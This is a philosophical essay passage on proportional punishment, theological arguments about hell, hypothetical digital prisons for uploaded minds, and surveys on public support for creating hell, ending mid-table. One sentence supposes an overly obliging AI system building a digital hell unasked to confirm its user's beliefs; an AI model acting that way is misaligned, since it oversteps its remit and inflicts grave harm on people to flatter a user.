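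Kvanvig separately objects that even if every sin is infinitely bad, it doesn't follow that every sin deserves infinite punishment, because desert also depends on what the person intended. Killing someone is about the worst thing one person can do to another, yet a driver who kills by accident may deserve no punishment. A defender of hell can reply that a shoplifter, unlike the driver, is at least partly to blame, and that any fraction of an infinite amount is still infinite. A stronger objection would be that people are to blame only for the aspects of a wrong that they could understand. A shoplifter can understand that he is cheating a shop, but hardly that he is doing something infinitely bad.

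The defender can also say that our intuitions about nuns and saints do not extend to God. Perhaps deserved punishment levels off for mortal victims but becomes infinite for a divine one. Effingham accepts that this view is consistent, which is enough to rebut the claim that eternal punishment contradicts God's justice. But he sees no evidence for the sudden rise, and the existing evidence favours a cap.

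One advantage of treating every sin as infinitely grave is that nobody has to decide how many sins are enough for hell. A penal code that reserved endless punishment for the worst crimes would need a threshold. If the threshold were 10,000 victims, a man who tormented 10,000 digital minds for two years each would suffer forever, while a man who tormented 9,999 could serve at most 19,998 years. Retributivists who care about proportion could not defend that difference. To remove it, they would have to make every offender's sentence endless or make no sentence endless.

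The dignity argument does not work for a hell that humans run on a computer, because the victims would be people or digital minds, none of whom has infinite dignity. The community might claim enormous dignity for a murdered prophet, or for a digital mind far wiser and kinder than any human. If punishment increased in direct proportion to dignity, a crime against a victim with a thousand times the usual dignity would carry 20,000 years instead of 20. If Effingham is right about the cap, though, the extra dignity would add very little to the sentence. He also points out that most people no longer accept Aquinas's ranking of princes above commoners. We punish attacks on presidents more heavily mainly to protect democracy.

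If a religious court said instead that it was punishing the offence against God, the judge, the jailers and the victims would deserve the same sentence as the prisoner, since they have all sinned. The reply to Muse adds that every human penalty would be far too lenient, and that no intensity of pain would be too great. Even if the torment doubled every millisecond, the prisoner would not have received any fraction of what he deserved after two days or two thousand years, because the deserved punishment would be infinite.

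### Offences committed in hell

Other defenders of hell agree that no earthly sin deserves eternal punishment, but say that the damned go on sinning by hating or cursing God, and that every new sin earns more punishment. The philosopher Kenneth Himma has analysed this as the continuing-sin response to the proportionality problem. On this view, the damned can be punished forever without ever suffering more than they deserve.

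This works only if the damned sin fast enough. Suppose a murderer arrives deserving 40 years, and each year in hell he commits new sins that deserve some further amount. The table shows when he would have served everything he deserved. (The numbers are invented.)

| Further punishment deserved for each year served | Years until release |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 6 months | 80 |
| 9 tenths of a year | 400 |
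| 99 hundredths of a year | 4,000 |
| 1 year or more | Never |

The murderer would have to deserve a full year of torment for every year he spent cursing God, which is hard to believe of someone who cannot hurt anyone. A defender might say that cursing God is infinitely grave, but this repeats the dignity argument. If that argument worked, the murderer's earthly sins would already be enough to justify eternal punishment.

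The damned must also be free to stop sinning. If they can't help cursing God, they are no more to blame than a sleepwalker who smashes a window. If they can, some of them might repent. Effingham lists several philosophers who think people could always leave hell but may never choose to. That is possible, but they would have a great many chances to choose differently over eternity. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of repenting each century would have about a 37 per cent chance of still being in hell after 100 centuries and a 0.004 per cent chance after 1,000. If people can freely leave hell, it will empty out unless their chance of repenting shrinks as they grow more stubborn.

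Ordinary prisons already apply a modest version of the continuing-sin response, since a prisoner who attacks another inmate can receive a longer term. A digital prison could do the same if the prisoner really chose to attack someone, though his jailer would control far more about his life than the length of his sentence.

Suppose the jailer torments a murderer and then punishes him for cursing his tormentors. Most people would excuse much of what a man says under torture. Suppose the jailer also edits the program to remove any remorse, or restores the murderer every night from a copy saved when he was at his angriest. The jailer is now causing the murderer's offences. American courts acquit defendants whom officials induced to commit crimes they were not already disposed to commit, and a retributivist has an even better reason to acquit here, because an offence that someone else has programmed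 adds nothing to what the prisoner deserves. The jailer has deliberately caused wrongdoing in order to punish it, and may deserve punishment himself.

Even a jailer who never altered the program would be responsible for keeping it running, and he could prevent every further offence by pausing it. If he keeps the murderer running under conditions that will predictably make him offend, he can't treat the offences as an unfortunate obstacle to release. The same complaint applies to God if he keeps the damned in existence, as Kvanvig's argument from dependence assumes. Some believers reply that existence is a good which God will not take away, but a jailer who had made existence unbearable could hardly say the same.

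A community could therefore lengthen a digital prisoner's sentence after a hearing on a new crime he freely committed, but it could not declare in advance that he would keep deserving more punishment forever. If he were running at high speed, someone would have to pause him for the hearing, as for a review.

C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer, thought the gates of hell are locked from the inside. A digital prison built on that principle would release prisoners whenever they asked. It would be much less frightening, but it would not satisfy anyone who wanted murderers to serve a deserved term, because a murderer could leave on the first day.

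### Hells that come to an end

Other believers accept that people are punished after death but deny that the punishment lasts forever. In the Mishnah, Rabbi Akiva teaches that the judgment of the wicked in Gehinnom, the place of punishment after death, lasts twelve months. Rabbi Yohanan ben Nuri shortens it to the seven weeks between Passover and Shavuot. The Talmud makes exceptions for heretics, informers and some others, who suffer for generations. But Akiva's teaching gives Jewish retributivists a specific limit, which the philosophical arguments about hell do not. If God punishes ordinary sinners for one year, a human court that imposed two thousand years would need to explain why it was so much stricter.

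Finite punishments can also be extremely long. Holdier reports that in some Buddhist traditions a stay in hell can last for millions of years, unless the bodhisattva Kṣitigarbha helps the sufferer escape sooner. A community that followed this model could run a digital hell for longer than humans have existed and still deny that anyone's punishment was infinite.

Effingham notes that Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim, who taught in fourteenth-century Damascus, raised a problem much like the one about proportion. Both argued that the Fire would eventually end, although most Sunni scholars thought that unbelievers would remain in it forever. The two had some textual support from the exception in verse 11:107 of the Qur'an, which says that the wretched will stay in the Fire as long as the heavens and the earth endure, except as God wills. Ibn al-Qayyim also argued that God's wise purpose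 in punishing is to purify people, so the punishment has no point once they are pure.

In a digital hell built to purify people, punishment would end only for prisoners who changed. The rest would stay, just as Ryberg's unrepentant prisoner would remain open to further punishment for ten thousand years. The community would also need to set a maximum term, because a human operator could not know, as God might, that everyone will eventually be purified.

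Annihilationists believe that God eventually ends the existence of the damned. In Holdier's account, they suffer for as long as their sins warrant and are then extinguished. A computer operator could easily do the same to a digital prisoner by deleting the program, but if the prisoner has already suffered everything he deserves, deletion is an extra punishment by retributivist standards. The annihilationist can answer that God merely stops giving the sinner life, which God never owed anyone. A state probably could not say the same about a mind it had uploaded by force.

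Kvanvig doubts that annihilation is milder than eternal punishment. We usually consider the death penalty more severe than life in prison, so ending someone's existence may be worse than leaving him in a dull and disappointing afterlife. The comparison changes if hell involves elaborate torments like those Dante describes. Deleting a digital prisoner would plainly be more merciful than torturing him endlessly.

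Universalists think that everyone will finally be reconciled with God. Kvanvig objects that if this is necessarily true, people's choices make no difference to where they end up. If it only happens to be true, God might still have sent people to hell forever, and his goodness should rule out even that possibility. The second half of the objection applies well to laws, whatever it shows about God. A legislature that authorised endless digital punishment would have done something wrong even if no judge ever imposed it, because it would have accepted that a judge may do so.

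### Leaving judgment to God

Someone can believe that God justly punishes sinners forever and still deny that humans may do the same. Althaus et al. write in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that in both Christianity and Islam, God alone created hell and reserves judgment for himself. They know of no serious theologian who has recommended building a technological hell, and they expect most would call the idea blasphemous.

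The dignity argument itself supports this barrier. According to Effingham, one attraction of the argument is that it explains why only God can forgive sins. A mugger who wants forgiveness should ask the person he mugged, not the judge. If God is the injured party, he decides whether to forgive, and a human jailer who punishes on his behalf might be punishing someone God has already pardoned. On Reiman's account, the state gets its right to punish from the victims it represents, but no court can show that God has appointed it to inflict infinite punishment on his behalf.

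The reply to Muse questions whether a state that may punish terrible crimes must ignore infinitely serious ones. We normally think that the torture of a child is the state's business. A Christian can't answer that God has reserved all punishment for himself. In his letter to the Romans, Paul tells believers to leave vengeance to God, but a few verses later he calls the ruler God's servant, who carries out wrath on wrongdoers.

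The best answer is that rulers are responsible only for punishing the harm people do to one another, while God deals with whatever else their sins deserve. Jewish tradition includes a similar view, that heaven may impose punishment an earthly court cannot. A believer who accepts this division can support a twenty-year prison sentence for a murderer she expects to burn forever. She has no reason to lengthen it, because any further punishment he deserves is God's concern.

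The reply to Muse raises a further difficulty. If everyone deserves infinite suffering and deserved suffering is good, then inventing anaesthetics was terrible, whoever has the right to punish. Believers can answer that God commands people to relieve suffering and love their enemies. That is enough to condemn a digital hell, but it relies on God's commands and leaves in place the claim that deserved suffering is good, which most believers would not want to defend.

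A barrier of this kind also depends on people understanding their religion correctly. Althaus and co-authors suggest that fanatics might build a hell to make their scriptures come true. The jihadist group ISIS, for example, attached great importance to the Syrian town of Dabiq because a saying attributed to Muhammad names it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. An overly obliging AI system might even create a hell unasked, to confirm its user's beliefs. In Qur'an 4:56, God replaces the skin of the damned whenever it burns through, so that they keep feeling the fire. An operator could do much the same by repairing a digital body. When Althaus and co-authors surveyed people in six countries, some agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist.

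### Whether believers in hell contradict themselves

*Hell*, a page from the Christian organisation Eternal Perspective Ministries, says that "to argue against Hell is to argue against justice". Someone who believes this can also believe that nobody should suffer more than he deserves. According to the dignity argument, sinners deserve more punishment than they otherwise would, and according to the continuing-sin response, the punishment they deserve keeps growing, but neither allows God to punish them more than they deserve. Both sides reject undeserved punishment, but they disagree about whether this ever requires God to stop punishing someone.

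A retributivist community can accept unlimited punishment without contradicting itself. If its members believe that every sin deserves infinite suffering, telling them that punishment must fit the crime will not change their minds. Their belief is easier to challenge when they try to apply it in a courtroom.

One challenge to basing human sentences on the doctrine of hell concerns evidence. To defend hell against Effingham's cap, believers have to say that human intuitions cannot tell us what an offence against God deserves. But human judges have only human intuitions, so a judge who used the doctrine to sentence a murderer to a million years of digital torment would be claiming to know what the doctrine's defenders say nobody can know. She could appeal to revelation instead, but the texts describe what God will do and don't instruct human judges to do the same.

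Muse also argues that critics should distrust their own horror at hell, because thoughtful and holy people have not shared it. Two Catholic saints, Padre Pio and Alphonsus Liguori, thought they deserved hell themselves. The essay replying to him argues that virtually nobody without a religious commitment has ever endorsed eternal torment, so such testimony is better evidence about the commitment than about desert. That may underestimate how vengeful people can be. Althaus and co-authors think extreme retributive feelings may not be unusual among atheists either, and they quote the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who has described his own fantasy of making Hitler suffer as if in hell.

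The saints' example is also awkward for Muse's side because Padre Pio and Liguori applied the doctrine to themselves and hoped for mercy. If members of a community believe they deserve hell but expect God to spare them, they would be demanding that a murderer suffer a punishment they hope to escape. In the Gospel of Matthew, a king forgives a servant a debt of ten thousand talents, and the servant then has a man jailed for owing him a hundred denarii, about 1/600,000 as much. The king learns of this and hands the servant over to the torturers until he pays everything he owed. Believers in eternal punishment can find support in that ending, but the servant is punished for refusing to show mercy to someone else.

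## Surveys and experiments on how much punishment people want

Some people might want a man-made hell even if theologians regard it as blasphemy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and co-authors, reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It analyses the answers of the 1,084 who passed checks for honesty and attention.

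### How many people would create hell

Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell didn't exist, or stopped existing, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

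People can click "agree" without thinking, so Althaus and co-authors focused on respondents who met three conditions. These respondents rated their agreement with the statement at least 5 out of 7. They chose "Forever" rather than "Minutes", "Millions of years" or "Not at all" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain. They also said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. The table compares simple agreement with the share who met all three conditions.

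| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: the other four countries | Met all three conditions: US, UK and Pakistan | Met all three conditions: China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Belief in hell does not explain these differences well. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, yet the Chinese rates were close to those in Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Pakistan, which is mostly Muslim, had rates like those in Britain and America.

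The third condition makes the measure too strict for judging whether people believe in a punishment ceiling. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so the measure excludes someone who would torture only a few dozen dictators forever, even though that person thinks some crimes have no ceiling. The share who chose "Forever" is a better guide to how many people hold this view. It was 18–19 per cent in Britain and America and 32–43 per cent in the other four countries. Everyone else chose no pain at all or a finite period, which could still be millions of years.

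More than half of all participants said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7 per cent or more. Since no more than 43 per cent chose "Forever" in any country, some people must have said that others deserve endless pain without saying that those others should suffer it. They may have answered carelessly, or they may have thought that mercy should prevail or that only God may inflict such a punishment. In the latter cases, desert would permit punishment without requiring it.

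### Careless answers

Someone who clicked at random would have a three in seven chance of agreeing that we should create hell and a one in eleven chance of choosing "Forever", and would almost always choose 1 per cent or higher on the slider for the last question. So about 4 per cent of random clickers would meet all three conditions, well below the 11 to 25 per cent in the survey.

People who always choose the most extreme answer are a bigger problem, because they would meet every condition. To catch them, Althaus and co-authors used an earlier question about what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and excluded anyone whose two percentages added up to more than 110. Before the checks, a quarter of Chinese participants said that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserves eternal pain. Afterwards, the top quarter of answers started at 10 per cent.

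Some of the remaining answers were still unreliable, especially in Pakistan, where only 13 per cent of participants passed the checks. Of those, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Some of the others may have wanted hell as a deterrent, without wanting anyone to suffer there for long. In a stricter sample of 748 people from all six countries, the results were similar but somewhat less retributive.

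Even respondents who read the questions carefully may not have meant their answers literally. Althaus and co-authors suspect that many people answered as if the question were "Evil people: Yay or boo?" Translation may also have changed the meaning of some questions, although the researchers used professional translators.

The samples were not representative. Of the Americans recruited through one website, 39 per cent were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of those recruited through another. The lower figure is much closer to the national one. The British and American rates for simple agreement came from the first website and those for the other four countries from the second, so some of the apparent difference between countries could be a difference between the people each website recruited.

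Support for creating hell correlated only weakly (0.25) with sadism, which the survey measured with a scale that does not mention deserved suffering. Squaring the correlation suggests that differences in sadism account for about 6 per cent of the variation in how participants ranked on the hell question. Support correlated more strongly (0.37) with the view that society should always follow one's own core principles, whether or not other people agree. Many people who would create hell may therefore not enjoy cruelty at all, and a retributivist community could not protect itself just by keeping sadists out of its courts.

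### Sentences for ordinary crimes

In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) tested what affects people's judgements about sentences for ordinary crimes by changing the details of a crime. Someone who punishes for desert should care about how serious the crime was and why the offender did it. Someone who punishes to deter should care about how hard the crime is to detect, because a criminal who expects to escape needs a stronger threat, and about publicity, because a sentence can only deter other people if they hear about it.

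In the first study, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime, such as embezzling from an employer or illegally dumping toxic waste. A more serious crime or a worse motive raised the average punishment from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Making the crime harder to detect, or giving the sentence more publicity, had no significant effect on the punishment.

The second study, with 329 students, used a stronger contrast. One offender embezzled money to help underpaid workers overseas, and the other dumped toxic waste for personal profit. The students gave the embezzler three to four weeks in jail and the polluter a year. They noticed how hard each crime was to detect, but again ignored it when choosing a sentence. Moral outrage accounted for part of the effect of seriousness and motive on the sentences.

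The researchers then asked 96 of these students to sentence the offender twice more, once by what he deserved and once by what would deter others. The students' original sentences had averaged 3.8 on the seven-point scale. The new ones averaged 3.7 for desert and 4.8 for deterrence. The students gave harsher sentences for deterrence whether or not the crime was hard to detect, so they seem to have understood deterrence simply as harsher punishment.

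For these crimes, desert led to milder sentences than deterrence did. This fits the view that desert restrains punishment, but it does not show that the students regarded the deserved sentence as a maximum. When told to think about deterrence, they went beyond the deserved sentence without apparent difficulty. A better test would give people good evidence that a longer sentence would prevent crimes and see whether they still refused to impose more than the offender deserved.

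The students treated the deserved sentence as the amount to impose, as a positive retributivist would. If desert only sets a ceiling, as negative retributivists hold, an easily detected crime should often get less than the deserved sentence, because a milder threat would be enough to deter it. The students did not give lower sentences for such crimes.

In a third study, 351 students could direct a company's resources towards catching an embezzler or preventing similar crimes. They gave prevention an average of 5.5 out of 7 and catching the culprit 4.2. But when they were told that the embezzler was in custody and asked to choose a sentence, they still ignored how hard the crime was to detect. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that people may support deterrence as a social goal and still think about desert when they judge a particular offender.

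*The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment* (Carlsmith, 2006) reports three further studies of people's motives for punishing. According to Science News' *Why people punish*, many people say that they punish only to deter crime, but their decisions as mock jurors pointed overwhelmingly to retribution. Carlsmith told the magazine that "people don't seem to know why they punish".

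The first three studies used only Princeton students, but *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two studies with nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence when these were described in the abstract, but rejected their consequences. Similarly, someone who agrees that evil people should suffer forever might object after seeing one particular prisoner's ten-thousandth year in hell. The comparison is imperfect because a law based on deterrence can conflict with people's sense of desert, whereas people who want to create hell think its prisoners deserve to be there.

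It is less clear whether people increase a sentence because the offender is dangerous. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson varied the seriousness of an offence and the offender's risk of reoffending. They found that more serious offences got longer sentences, but the risk of reoffending made no difference. Monahan and Ruggiero's subjects, by contrast, thought that offenders who were likely to reoffend deserved years more in prison. McLeod's proposal to fix the maximum sentence before considering future risks would be useful if Monahan and Ruggiero's result is right, and would do little harm if it is wrong.

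None of these experiments could show whether people would accept a two-thousand-year sentence. In the second study, the crimes were embezzlement and pollution, and the longest sentence available was life in prison. The students chose a year for the polluter, which shows that they did not simply want as much punishment as possible, but not what they would choose for someone who had tormented 10,000 minds.

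### Agreement about rank but not amount

In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban find that people's intuitions about the crimes at the centre of criminal law are specific and similar across cultures. They describe these crimes as physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions. They argue that people agree enough about these crimes for courts to use desert, contrary to a common complaint from its critics.

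*The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) reports a study in which people ranked 24 crimes by how much punishment each offender deserved. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.95, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means that everyone gives the same ranking. In a large group, a W of 0.95 means that two people's rankings correlate at about 0.95 on average. People agree about as closely when they compare the brightness of groups of spots. W was 0.52 for travel-magazine readers who ranked eight destinations, and 0.095 for economists who ranked the top twenty journals in their own field.

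This agreement is about ordinal proportionality. In *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, Robinson (2013) says that people agree on relative blameworthiness, but not on the specific sentence for each case. According to Jones and colleagues, a society first has to anchor the scale by choosing a punishment for its worst crime, such as death, life in prison or fifteen years.

They argue that the ranking is then enough to produce specific sentences because there are many distinguishable crimes and a limited range of punishments. Digital punishment would remove that limit. If a court spaced 24 crimes evenly over a range of 24 years, neighbouring sentences would differ by one year, so adding two years to a sentence would change its rank. If the range were 20,000 years, the gap would be about 833 years, and a judge could add 800 years to a burglar's sentence without raising it above the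 sentence for the next most serious crime.

Other scholars doubt that the agreement extends very far. In *A Core of Agreement*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) accept that people everywhere judge wrongdoing with largely similar mental processes, but argue that their judgements vary significantly between cultural groups. They note that both sides accept that people disagree about some conduct, including whether it should be a crime at all. Dolinko, Moore's critic, had earlier doubted that anyone could rank crimes as different as insider trading, bribing a mine-safety inspector and burning a cross on a Black family's lawn.

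This dispute matters for a community with unusual laws. Its members might agree with outsiders that murder is worse than theft but disagree about how serious blasphemy is. Crimes against digital minds could be just as hard to rank. No participant in these studies had to judge someone who deletes a mind and restores it an hour later.

### Whether equal suffering satisfies avengers

People who sentence strangers on paper have little reason to want revenge. Victims may want more punishment, and the talion is supposed to satisfy them by making the offender suffer equally. In 2009 the psychologists Mario Gollwitzer and Markus Denzler tested this explanation against the alternative that avengers want the offender to understand why he is suffering. Participants could take revenge on a partner who had treated them unfairly in a laboratory task. Revenge satisfied them only if the partner showed that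 he understood the reason for it, and seeing him suffer by chance was not enough. Gollwitzer and two other colleagues reported similar results in 2011.

These findings count against the idea that victims need the offender's suffering to match their own. If an offender can acknowledge his crime in the first year, the next 1,999 years may add little to his victims' satisfaction. But the wrongs in these experiments were trivial, such as a partner's greed, and an acknowledgement may not satisfy the parents of a murdered child. Victims might also want more punishment indefinitely if the offender never acknowledges his crime.

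Even people who try to return exactly what they received may return more. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), the neuroscientist Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that measured the force. Each person had instructions to match the force of the other's last press, and did not know that the other had the same instructions. The force rose by an average of about 38 per cent per turn. At that rate, it would be about thirteen times as great after eight turns.

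The researchers proposed that people press harder than they realise because the brain reduces the sensation of a force that one's own body produces. When participants controlled the force with a joystick instead of pressing directly, they matched it much more accurately. The experiment is therefore a better model of a fist fight than of a court, since a judge who sentences someone to five years does not use physical force himself. An operator who types a number into a digital prison is more like the person with the joystick. He could reproduce a victim's suffering precisely, but he would still have to decide how much of it the prisoner deserved.

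### What a minority could do in a community

Most people seem to think punishment should have a limit, since they give moderate sentences for ordinary crimes and do not choose endless pain even for the worst offenders. The evidence does not show that they agree on what that limit is. For the worst crimes, it might be thirty years for one person and a million for another, and a substantial minority appears to accept no limit.

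How much that minority matters depends partly on how the community makes decisions. Suppose 12 per cent of its members would create hell, and it chooses juries of twelve at random. A jury would then have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of having a majority of them. If 25 per cent would create hell, those chances rise to 97 per cent and about 1 in 70.

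A majority vote would therefore protect most offenders from endless punishment, but averaging the jurors' proposals would not. If eleven jurors proposed 20 years and one proposed a million, the average would be more than 83,000 years, while the median would still be 20. One extreme juror could also have considerable influence if the jury had to be unanimous, because the others might accept a much longer sentence to get a verdict.

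A retributivist community might also attract far more of these people than a random sample would contain. If 12 per cent of the surrounding population would create hell, and they were ten times as likely as everyone else to join, they would make up about 58 per cent of the community, enough to win a majority vote. The survey does not estimate how much more likely they would be to join, but it found that willingness to create hell correlated with wanting one's own principles enforced on everybody, which suggests that some of them might find a strict penal code appealing.

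Voting rules protect prisoners only if the community also controls the computers. Imprisoning someone for decades takes guards, cooks and officials, many of whom could refuse, but one person with a suitable computer might be able to run a digital prison alone. Althaus and co-authors point out that powerful AI could make carrying out a preference as quick and abstract as answering a survey. It would then be less reassuring that people might not act on their survey answers, because a careless answer might be enough to start the punishment.

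## Defending a cap to a retributivist community on its own terms

Someone who wants a retributivist community to give up two-thousand-year sentences may herself think that nobody deserves to suffer. If that is her only argument, few members will listen, because they reject its premise. She could instead try to show that their own beliefs about desert forbid such sentences. Bennett similarly said that a defender of proportionality should appeal to values the critic has reason to accept.

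### Reasoning from conjecture

The American philosopher John Rawls described this kind of argument in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). He thought citizens of a democracy should justify important laws to each other by reasons that people of different faiths could accept. But some citizens believe their own religion or philosophy conflicts with democracy. An outsider can then reason from conjecture, which means she starts from what she takes their basic doctrines to be and tries to show that they can still endorse democratic principles. Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative", so she must explain her aims and make clear that she does not assert the premises herself.

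Her claim is conditional. A doctor who is not a Muslim can correctly tell a sick patient that Islamic law excuses the ill from fasting in Ramadan. Similarly, an opponent of all retribution can tell a court that if a murderer deserves at most forty years of punishment, it must not make him live through forty thousand.

Rawls wanted conjecture to end in support for constitutional democracy. A cap on punishment is a much smaller demand, since a community ruled by priests could adopt one without changing anything else.

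One objection is that the speaker is insincere, because she offers reasons that don't move her. In a 2012 article, the law professor Micah Schwartzman developed Rawls's short account of conjecture and defended it against this objection and two others: that conjecture is cultural imperialism, and that outsiders have no authority to interpret a doctrine. He can't treat insincerity as a minor fault, because he holds, according to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*, that people owe each other sincerity when they justify their actions, and that officials who lack it show disrespect and corrupt public debate.

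Conjecture can meet even this strict standard if the speaker states her own view and believes that her conclusion follows from the community's view. She would be lying if she pretended to think that murderers deserve pain, or if she presented an inference that she thought was invalid. Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, adds that she must be open to changing her mind. If she studies the community's code and concludes that it permits two thousand years, she has to stop claiming otherwise.

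A critic of retributivism who argues for a ceiling can also seem to accept any punishment below it. A judge might quote her in support of a forty-year sentence, although she thinks the murderer deserves no punishment. Rawls's rule gives her some protection, because she has already said that she doesn't assert the retributivist premises. She may still decide that she shouldn't help justify a forty-year sentence, even to prevent one of two thousand years.

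### Who should make the argument

Clayton and Stevens, two political theorists, think believers may find even a sincere outsider biased, arrogant, insincere or unqualified. Some Christian apologists will debate the existence of God with non-believers but refuse to discuss scripture with them. Full disclosure can make believers' distrust worse, because an outsider who says she considers a belief false, and then explains what would follow from it, may appear to be humouring her audience. Clayton and Stevens would leave most of the persuading to people who share the faith.

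Wong's counterexample is a speech by Bernie Sanders, a secular Jewish senator, at the evangelical Liberty University in 2015. Sanders told about 12,000 people that he was no expert on the Bible, then quoted Matthew and Amos against economic inequality. Some students appreciated his honesty, and a few became supporters. This shows that an outsider can get a community to listen, but it is weak evidence that he can change its views, because most of the audience stayed conservative.

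Badano and Nuti (2019), in *The limits of conjecture*, doubt that the method would persuade many people, no matter who used it. Their example is the effort to stop young European Muslims from joining violent groups. A persuasive speaker would need to know the religion well and know which beliefs were influencing each listener, so in practice the speaker would have to be a local imam. Each step from the doctrine to the political conclusion gives reasonable people another chance to disagree. If an argument has five steps, and four in five listeners accept each step independently of the others, it persuades about one listener in three.

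Their third doubt is that doctrine rarely causes radicalisation. They attribute radicalisation mainly to exclusion, discrimination and isolation, and point to the Danish city of Aarhus, which offers people at risk a mentor and help with work and housing. Anger may likewise explain a community's harsh penal code better than any theory of desert does. But judges normally have to justify their sentences by referring to the code, so an argument about what the code permits could influence a court even if it would not sway an angry teenager.

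### Limits that believers argue for themselves

The Sudanese-born legal scholar Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im examined international law's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment in a 1992 chapter, which he later included in *Muslims and Global Justice*. Muslims who believe that God commanded courts to cut off a thief's hand will not call the penalty cruel just because foreigners do. An-Na'im argued that limits on such punishments have to come from a debate among Muslims, in terms they recognise as Islamic. People from other cultures can contribute through dialogue, but cannot settle the matter for them. In a passage that opens Baderin (2010), *Abdullahi An-Na'im's Philosophy on Islam and Human Rights*, he gives the practical reason that human rights work only where people find them culturally and religiously legitimate enough to act on them.

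An-Na'im did not expect this debate to abolish amputation in Islamic law. He emphasised the law's conditions for imposing it. The state must first secure a decent standard of living for everyone, the definition of theft is narrow, and the standard of proof is very strict. He thought no Muslim country was likely to meet these conditions soon, so believers could accept the penalty in principle and oppose carrying it out.

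A dissenter in a retributivist community could use the same strategy. She could grant that the man who tormented 10,000 digital minds deserves 20,000 years and still ask whether the court has proved that the program in its custody is that man, that it suffers exactly as much as the operator claims, and that nobody can tamper with the sentence thousands of years from now. Her task is easier than An-Na'im's in one respect, because the Qur'an prescribes amputation for theft, while no scripture prescribes digital punishment.

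Her task may also be dangerous. An-Na'im's teacher, Mahmud Mohamed Taha, led a small reform movement in Sudan that protested peacefully against human rights violations, and in January 1985 the government publicly executed him in Khartoum as an apostate and heretic. If the argument is left to insiders, they alone bear this risk. Clayton and Stevens think society should compensate citizens who do more than their share of the persuading, but it is hard to see what would compensate someone whose community might imprison her for a thousand years. Outsiders beyond the community's reach therefore have a reason to speak, even if they are less convincing.

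An outsider who argues for a cap should expect suspicion. Safi, in *Human Rights and Cultural Reform*, examines scholars who recommend cross-cultural dialogue with the Middle East and finds that much of what they call dialogue is an exercise of dominance. A retributivist community could ask why it should take lessons in proportion from a country where a judge sentenced a burglar to 292 years. That is a fair question about the outsider's motives and her country's record, but it doesn't affect whether her conclusion follows from the community's beliefs.

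### Whether every culture limits retribution

If all the doctrines contained the same limit, an outsider would have less to learn about each one. The political scientist Alison Dundes Renteln argued in *International Human Rights* (1990) that they do. She wanted a basis for human rights that nobody could dismiss as Western, so she looked for principles that societies already shared. Her main example was retribution tied to proportionality. She gathered evidence on feuds, compensation and the talion from many parts of the world and concluded that the principle was universal. She thought it could support a common standard against arbitrary killing and other violence.

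A universal belief can be wrong. Slavery was unjust even though many societies accepted it. This objection matters if Renteln's evidence has to show that proportionality is correct, but much less for conjecture, where the outsider only needs her audience to believe in proportionality already.

It is less certain that the shared belief favors restraint. *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* accepts that people in both traditional and modern societies think an evil calls for a response of equal force, but doubts that this principle is a good basis for restraint, because it can also lead to retaliation and revenge. An injured family following the principle would have to stop at equal force, but it would also have to strike back.

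The historical record supports the doubt. Hammurabi's code, for example, could balance two families' losses by killing a builder's innocent son. A community could believe in that kind of proportion and still give individuals no protection. The surveys also found much more agreement on how crimes rank than on how much punishment each deserves. An outsider therefore has reason, from Renteln's evidence, to expect most communities to accept some link between the size of a wrong and the size of the response, but will have to find the upper limit in the particular community's own beliefs.

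### The argument for a cap

The following argument uses premises that many retributivists hold.

1. A court may punish someone only because he deserves it for a wrong he did.
2. Desert has a measure, so for any wrong some punishments are more than the offender deserves.
3. A court that punishes him beyond that measure wrongs him, as it would wrong an innocent person.
4. What counts towards the measure is what the punished mind undergoes.
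5. His wrong was finite, and a finite wrong has a finite measure.
6. Therefore there is a finite amount of experienced punishment that the court may not exceed.

Each premise rules out a way of extending the sentence. Without the first, a court could keep a murderer in prison after his deserved term to frighten other people. Without the second, no sentence could be excessive. Without the third, an excessive sentence might be a mistake, but the prisoner would have no complaint. Without the fourth, the court could run a digital prisoner faster and count only calendar years. The fifth rules out a sentence that never ends.

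Most retributivists accept something close to the first three premises, so Badano and Nuti's worry about long arguments is less serious here than one would expect from the number of steps. If 95 per cent of a community accepted each of the first three premises, 80 per cent accepted each of the last two, and acceptance of each premise was independent of the others, about 55 per cent would accept the whole argument, which would be enough for a majority vote but not for a unanimous jury.

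The argument forbids endless punishment and requires a community to defend a particular maximum in experienced time, but it doesn't determine what that maximum is. The community could accept all six lines and set the maximum for murder at a million years.

The table lists the premise that each kind of community could most easily reject, with a reply that relies on the community's own beliefs.

| Community | Premise it could reject | Its reason | A possible reply |
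|---|---|---|---|
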